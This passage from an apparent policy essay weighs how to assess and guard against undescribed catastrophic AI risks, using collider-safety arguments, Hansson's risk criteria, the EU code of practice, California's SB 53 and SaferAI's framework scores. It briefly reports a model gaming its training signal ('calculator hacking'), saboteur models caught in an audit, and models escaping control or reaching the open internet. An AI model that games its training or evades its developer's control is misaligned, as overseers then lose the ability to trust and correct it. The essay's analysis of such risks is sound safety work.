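The reasoning resembles the rule of three with a very large n. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction and Ord and colleagues' allowance for a mistake in the argument both apply here and make the limit much weaker.

The natural collisions must also resemble the artificial ones in every way that matters. Physicists disagreed about whether they did for another feared product of the collider, the strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert any ordinary matter it touched into more of the same. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that iron nuclei from space had hit iron nuclei on the Moon about 10²⁸ times without converting the Moon. But the collider would use gold, which is much rarer in cosmic rays than iron. Its beams would also meet head-on, so a strangelet might come out almost at rest, whereas one made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would move so fast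 that it might break up before doing any harm.

*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, 1999) therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, where some of the products would be slow. Any dangerous strangelets would eventually drift into stars and make them explode, but astronomers see only a few such explosions per galaxy in a thousand years. This argument has a gap too, because strangelets that lasted for a tiny fraction of a second would decay long before they reached a star, while one made in a collider might still have time to touch ordinary matter.

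Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, examined ways these limits could fail, but noted that these failures would leave the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets untouched. Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on that case. They thought the assumptions needed to escape the Moon argument were very unlikely, and wrote that "no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". This is fair, but it means the record is only as reliable as the theory people use to decide which differences to ignore.

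The same problem arose with the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Cosmic rays hit the Earth with more than enough energy to make anything the collider could. But Giddings and Mangano (2008) calculated in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* that an uncharged black hole made by cosmic rays would move fast enough to pass straight through the Earth, and even the Sun. One made in the collider might be slow enough to stay in the Earth and grow. The Earth's survival is therefore poor evidence that uncharged black holes made in the collider would be harmless.

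Giddings and Mangano closed this gap with white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop fast black holes. Where they were uncertain, they made the assumptions least favourable to their conclusion, with black holes growing as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars. Even under these assumptions, any black hole that could consume the Earth before the Sun died would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old.

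The argument in its simple form covered every danger at once, but repairing it made it narrower. Physicists discovered which differences mattered by describing strangelets and black holes in detail, and the calculation about dense stars covers only black holes. A more powerful machine also needs a new analysis. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) provides one for a proposed collider with about seven times the energy.

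### Whether AI has a comparable record

To bound the risk from AI threats nobody has described in this way, a developer would need a very large number of past trials that resembled the new model's use in every way that mattered. Any disaster in those trials would also have to be visible by now.

Public use of earlier models is the obvious candidate, and OpenAI has studied how well it predicts what a new model will do. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

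The predicted rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming its training signal that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the large errors arose because the simulation imperfectly imitated the model's tools and other surroundings. Without that problem, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so what people asked one model was a decent guide to what they would ask the next.

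This is useful evidence about ordinary chat with models released a few months apart. It doesn't cover business accounts, coding agents or software that calls the model directly, all of which Williams and colleagues left out. They also simulated only one reply at a time, so they would miss a danger that developed over a long project. They expected to detect a new kind of misaligned behaviour only at rates above about 0.003%, or 30,000 cases in a billion.

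The comparison fails when a new model can do something that no earlier model could. If earlier models couldn't have designed a new weapon, their harmless record can't show what will happen once a model can. METR had a better record to use when it reviewed Claude Opus 4.6, because the public was already using that model. A developer has no such record before it releases a model.

Harm from AI may also take longer to appear. A dangerous strangelet would have visibly transformed the Moon. But someone who learned something dangerous from a model last year may not have used it yet, and a company that reviewed the conversation would have counted it as harmless.

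Human research offers a longer record. People have done an enormous amount of science without destroying the world, and one could argue that AI research will be much the same, though its scale may be different. Suppose that people have done 300 million researcher-years of work without causing a certain kind of catastrophe. By the rule of three, the chance of causing one is below one in 100 million per researcher-year. If AI systems then did as much research every year as 10 million people, that record would still be consistent with a yearly risk of about 10%.

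If the feared event is a new class of weapon, the record isn't clean, because physicists produced one between 1930 and 1945. Researchers also build on each other's results, so their work isn't a series of independent trials, and a discovery that was out of reach for centuries can become easy within a few years. If the feared event is human extinction, people could only have observed a clean record.

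A similar argument about misuse is that many scientists already know enough to do great harm, and very few have tried. This is weak evidence about what would happen if a model gave the same ability to anyone who asked, because those scientists spent years training, usually among colleagues who would notice odd behaviour, and had careers to lose.

A theory of which differences matter would make it easier to choose the right comparison. Jaffe and colleagues observe that if total energy were the measure of danger, hitting a baseball would be riskier than any collision in a particle collider. Physicists know that the energy has to be concentrated in a tiny space, so they know which natural collisions to count. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. A new model might resemble its predecessor on every benchmark but differ in an ability that makes a disaster possible.

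The comparison works better if a developer restricts the model to actions that people have already taken many times. The cosmic-ray argument applies to any collision that resembles the natural ones closely enough, even if an AI designed the experiment. Similarly, the company with the materials laboratory could let its agent use only ingredients, temperatures and quantities that factories had used millions of times. The factories' record would then put an upper limit on the danger from each step, even if nobody understood what the agent was trying to make. It would not put a limit on the danger from an unusual sequence of ordinary steps, and the company built the agent to find such sequences.

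## Whether an unspecified threat can guide a decision

A company that can neither find an undescribed danger nor put a limit on it still has to decide whether to release its model. Critics can argue that an unspecified threat doesn't help the company decide, because anyone can raise one against any choice, including doing nothing.

### An argument that works against everything

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, an article on nanotechnology, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) uses the term "mere possibility argument" for the reasoning that because a technology could lead to a disaster, nobody should develop it. Enthusiasts reverse the argument when they claim that because a technology could end disease, people must develop it.

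Someone can always imagine how a choice might lead to disaster, even the choice of whether to drop a pencil. If a bare possibility were enough to rule out a choice, a company could not release a new model, because somebody might use it to invent a weapon. It could not withhold the model either, because the model might have supplied the only defence against somebody else's weapon.

Hansson still thinks that some of these arguments deserve weight, and he offers two tests for sorting them. The first is to look for an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and important. Nanotechnology might produce implants that control people's behaviour, but similar implants might let disabled people move again. The second is to ask whether the harm would be just as likely without the technology. Nanotechnology might widen the gap between people who have it and people who don't, but so might any useful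 invention.

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model that designs new materials far more reliably than any earlier one. A critic says it might lead to a weapon, though nobody has described one. The model might also lead to better batteries or safer medical implants, which is a good argument against withholding it permanently but a weaker one against another month of checks. Most of the benefits would still be available in a month, while nobody could uninvent the weapon. But if the model would lead to a treatment that saved 100,000 lives a year, a month's delay would mean about 8,000 more deaths.

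The result of the second test depends on what else people can use. If anyone can already download a model with the same ability, withholding this one prevents very little. A company whose model is well ahead of the others can't use that as an excuse for releasing it, but once it does, all its rivals can use the excuse for their own models.

### When an unknown danger deserves weight

The main example in a second article, *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (Hansson, 2005), is a plan to release a genetically altered earthworm that aerates the soil better and would eventually replace the common one. Even if scientists had answered every specific worry about erosion and disease, Hansson thinks it would be reasonable to refuse, because the worm may have other bad effects that nobody has thought of. He gives four criteria for deciding when such a worry should count.

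One is asymmetry, meaning that one option is more uncertain than the other. Building a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark fails this test, as would dropping the pencil. Releasing the new worm is clearly more uncertain than keeping the old one. Releasing the materials model is also more uncertain than waiting a few weeks, because the world would go on much as before while we waited. The comparison with never releasing it is less clear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), opposes stopping AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and nobody knows what that world would be like either.

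Novelty matters because unknown dangers come mainly from things that nobody has tried. Putting a new substance into the stratosphere is novel in this sense, unlike building another bridge. The materials model counts as novel if it can do research that no earlier model could. A version that only answers faster doesn't count, so many releases wouldn't meet this criterion.

The third criterion is whether the effects are limited in space and time. A company can limit the effects of a model that runs only on its own computers by switching it off, but it can't recall a recipe that somebody has already copied. If it publishes the weights, it can't recall the model either.

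Finally, Hansson is more worried about interference with complex systems in balance, such as ecosystems and the atmosphere, because people may be unable to restore the balance. This criterion is the hardest to apply to an unknown weapon because it requires some idea of what the weapon would do. The argument that any new class of weapon would upset the balance between armed states is a guess about weapons in general.

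So the materials model clearly meets the first two criteria, meets the third if the company publishes its weights, and perhaps meets the fourth. That is a decent case for caution, and it doesn't depend on describing a specific weapon. The criteria don't determine how much caution is warranted, and Hansson offers them only as informal support for intuitive judgement. Two careful people could apply them and disagree. They are most useful for distinguishing a model with a new scientific ability from a routine upgrade, such as a faster chatbot.

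Caution can also keep scientists from finding out that a threat isn't real. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned scientists not to make polywater, a supposed form of water that might turn all the natural water on Earth into more of itself. Other scientists soon showed that polywater didn't exist. Hansson points out that if they had heeded the warning, they would not have repeated the experiments and might still not know this. A company worried about its materials model should therefore restrict who can use the model before restricting who can study it.

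How much evidence a company should want before it acts depends on what is at stake. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) gives the example of someone who checks a revolver, finds it empty and says he knows it is unloaded. If another person then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he will refuse. He has learned nothing new about the revolver, but the stakes have changed, so he can no longer ignore a small doubt. Similarly, a company whose tests have found nothing can reasonably treat its model as harmless when it plans next month's testing, but it should be less sure when it is about to publish the weights.

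Hansson concludes that people who make decisions about risk may act on evidence too weak for a scientific textbook, as long as scientists have judged it carefully. But he adds that if toxicologists accept weaker evidence that a chemical is harmful, they should in principle also accept weaker evidence in the basic biology behind it, and nobody can re-examine a whole science that way. Similarly, an adviser in 1930 who took every weak sign of an atomic weapon seriously would have had to reopen most of what physicists believed about the nucleus.

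### Precautions that need no named threat

When the evidence is this weak, it makes sense to prefer precautions that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Szilard's secret patent was one, since the secrecy would have done almost no harm if chain reactions had been impossible. AI developers and governments can take several precautions that work without a description of the threat, though some are much more burdensome than others.

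The simplest trigger is the amount of computing power a developer has used. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and its developer then has extra duties. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to meet those duties. The chairs of the group that drafted it had 5 to 15 companies in mind, and they warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. If none of those models is dangerous, the trigger will have created a lot of unnecessary paperwork. It could also miss a dangerous model trained with less computing power. A trigger based on general research ability would be closer to the worry, but research ability is much harder to measure.

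A safety margin means acting before a test result reaches a dangerous level. Engineers get a lot of unplanned protection from margins, because a bridge built for twice the expected traffic will probably also stand up better to a flood. AI developers usually get less, because each of their margins applies to a single measured capability. If a company tightens its safeguards well before a model can help anyone make a virus, the change may give no protection against a weapon based on materials science. Margins also restrict people's use of a useful model sooner than necessary.

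In a staged release, a company first gives access to vetted users, then gradually to everyone else. It can stop or reverse the process if something looks wrong. Suppose one user in 100,000 would try to get a weapon out of the model. A first stage with 1,000 users has only about a 1% chance of including such a person, so it is fairly safe, but the company learns little about deliberate misuse. It is more likely to learn from a well-meaning chemist who notices that the model has solved a problem she expected to take ten years. If there is no threat, the staged release has delayed everyone else's access unnecessarily and given the first users a head start on their competitors.

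Monitoring after release brings in many more people. A company can collect complaints, pay users who find flaws and watch public forums for uses it didn't expect. Developers who sign the EU code must usually also give some independent researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They normally can't delay publication of the researchers' findings by more than 30 business days. All this takes staff time and reduces users' privacy, even if there is nothing to find. Monitoring is also much weaker once people run a downloaded model on their own computers, where the company can't see what they do.

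Incident reporting takes less work, since a company with no incidents has little to report. Signatories have two days to report that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The reports go to the AI Office, an EU body, which can warn other companies, and those companies must take the warning into account when they next list their risks. A threat that one company did not foresee can then become a named threat for the rest, though this doesn't help if the first incident is the catastrophe. A regular exchange of reports might also have led Anthropic to notice sooner that its models had reached the open internet.

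The remaining option is to make society better able to withstand disasters in general. Hansson imagines a factory where engineers have calculated that a fire is too unlikely to justify sprinklers. He thinks the sprinklers may be worth having anyway, because the calculation covers only the causes of fire that the engineers thought of. In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic risks from AI. They worry that drastic restrictions would do harm if AI spread through society as slowly as earlier technologies did.

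Of the ways to prepare for an unspecified threat, building resilience is the least likely to be wasteful, because spare hospital beds and backup power are useful even in an ordinary bad winter. But the public pays for most of it, rather than the company that created the risk. It also requires knowing what kind of loss to prepare for. Sprinklers help protect a factory from fire whatever its cause, but they won't help with a gas leak.

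### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would try a precaution of this sort. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the purpose as slowing AI's self-improvement, and reports that the delay could grow over time. Anthropic can follow this rule without naming a threat, because it only has to recognise a frontier model and a kind of research. The rule also fits OpenAI's earlier concern that automated research might create new risks faster than anyone could identify them.

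*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Eli Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time the wait would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. If the wait applied throughout the period when AI was rapidly taking over its own development, the median estimate is that full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Lifland calls this "non-negligible" and also sees some value in practising the technique.

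Olle Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, is much less impressed in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that the company has six more generations of models before it can no longer control them, and that nobody makes any progress during the waits. Even then, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days.

Amodei would prefer a law that made every frontier company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, and let an agency extend the wait. Lifland estimates that this would delay the same two milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months. Häggström objects that Anthropic won't wait that long unless its competitors have to as well.

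These estimates count days gained, but for unspecified threats I think it matters more what assessors do with those days. Two weeks is plenty for a behavioural audit like the one in which an Anthropic researcher picked out three saboteurs in two hours. It would rarely be enough for chemists to make the materials a model had proposed and find out what they did. The wait also covers only AI research, so Anthropic could use a new model for materials research from the first day. If there is no threat, Anthropic loses two weeks of its best model's help with AI research in each generation. That is a small loss, which is presumably why the company could offer to accept it unilaterally.

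### What the EU code requires

Developers who sign the EU code must always consider four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Measure 2.1 also requires them to look for other risks, starting from five broad types in Appendix 1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. This resembles the first stage of STPA, where analysts begin with a few broad losses. Developers keep a risk they have identified if it comes specifically from the most advanced abilities, would have a significant impact on the European market and could spread widely.

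A new class of weapon could easily fall outside the four specified risks, but it would be a risk to public security. Appendix 1 also lists model abilities that might be sources of risk, and one entry covers the familiar kinds of weapon and "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities". A company that signs the code therefore can't ignore a possible new weapon merely because it isn't one of the four risks, though it could still fail to think of one.

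Measure 3.2 covers open-ended testing, which must look for unexpected behaviour and for the limits of what the model can do. However, the measure applies when a company analyses each risk it has already identified, and the testing is meant to improve its understanding of that risk. A company that has listed biological weapons must explore its model's abilities in biology without a fixed script, but the measure does not require it to explore the model's abilities in materials science unless it has already listed a risk that involves materials. Campos and colleagues propose broader testing, in which testers explore a model to find risks missing from the list.

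Signatories can still add unexpected risks to the list in other ways. They must run lighter tests throughout a model's life and broaden the assessment if the results justify it. They must also use what they learn from monitoring and near misses when they identify risks again. If a tester working on biology happened to discover something alarming about crystals, the company would have to consider it, but the discovery would be a matter of luck.

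Under Measure 4.1, a company decides whether each identified risk and the overall risk are acceptable, with a safety margin for each. The margin has to allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out everything the model could do, and safeguards that people get around. It also has to allow for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. This track record seems the most useful of these factors for unlisted threats. If a company had needed to add a threat to its list after each of its last three models, it would have a good reason to widen its margin for the overall risk.

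The European Commission doesn't set a size for the margin, though, and it lets companies express their estimates in words, so it is hard to know what a margin on "moderate" would be. Companies must at least report the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. The imaginary HAZOP team of 1930 should have recorded something similar when it rejected the question about radium.

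### California's narrower definition

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, has a much more closed definition of catastrophic risk. Like the framework that OpenAI wrote partly to comply with it, the law covers only foreseeable and material risks, with a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

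Suppose a terrorist used a model to invent a weapon made from a new material and killed 10,000 people with it. If the weapon was not one of the four kinds the law lists, and the model neither acted alone nor escaped control, this would not count as a catastrophic risk under the law. The advantage of a closed list is that companies know what the state expects and courts can decide whether they have done it. The EU code covers more risks but leaves more to each company's judgement.

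Amodei's legislative proposals would let the government block the release or training of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, with a clear process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Lifland supports this power but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the present state of risk assessment. Decisions based on an unspecified threat would probably be the most contested. Blocking a model on a hunch would be arbitrary, but a regulator that had to describe the weapon first could never act on an unspecified threat. Criteria like Hansson's would allow something in between, because a company could argue in public that its model wasn't really new or that it could reverse the release.

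### How the companies' own policies score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the group SaferAI, is the most detailed check on what companies have promised. It scores the published policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria. Identifying unknown risks, mainly through open-ended red-teaming, counts for 20% of the risk identification score and 5% of the total. Monitoring for novel risks after release is a separate criterion, worth just over 1% of the total.

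| Company | Overall score | Identifying unknown risks | Monitoring for novel risks after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 0% | 5% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 63% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 10% | 5% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 7% | 5% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% |
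| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 25% |

Amazon and G42 earned their few marks for indicating that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA for saying that it might test for "emerging risks". None of the twelve set out a process for discovering kinds of risk it hadn't already identified. Meta did much better on monitoring because it plans regular workshops on new threats and allows for "entirely new risk domains". But Stelling and colleagues point out that Meta would update its list only when a model could carry out a threat from beginning to end, which might be too late.

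A company that scored zero may still look for unspecified threats, because Stelling and colleagues scored only what the policies commit companies to do. Anthropic, for example, got no credit for the open-ended red-teaming it described in 2022. They also scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced. The criteria come from the proposal by Campos and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the ratings, so the companies were judged by SaferAI's own idea of good practice. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped G42 write its policy.

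The lack of a written promise still matters, because a company can drop an unwritten practice without anyone outside noticing. But companies have a reason not to put such promises in writing. Stelling and colleagues note that under SB 53 a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against promising to look for unknown dangers, since a court could later ask why the company missed one.

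A company could meet that concern by promising to search for unknown dangers rather than to find them. OpenAI's 2023 process for unknown unknowns came close to this. Outsiders could check whether a search team existed, how many people worked on it and whether it had sent its reports, though they can't check whether the company has found every danger.
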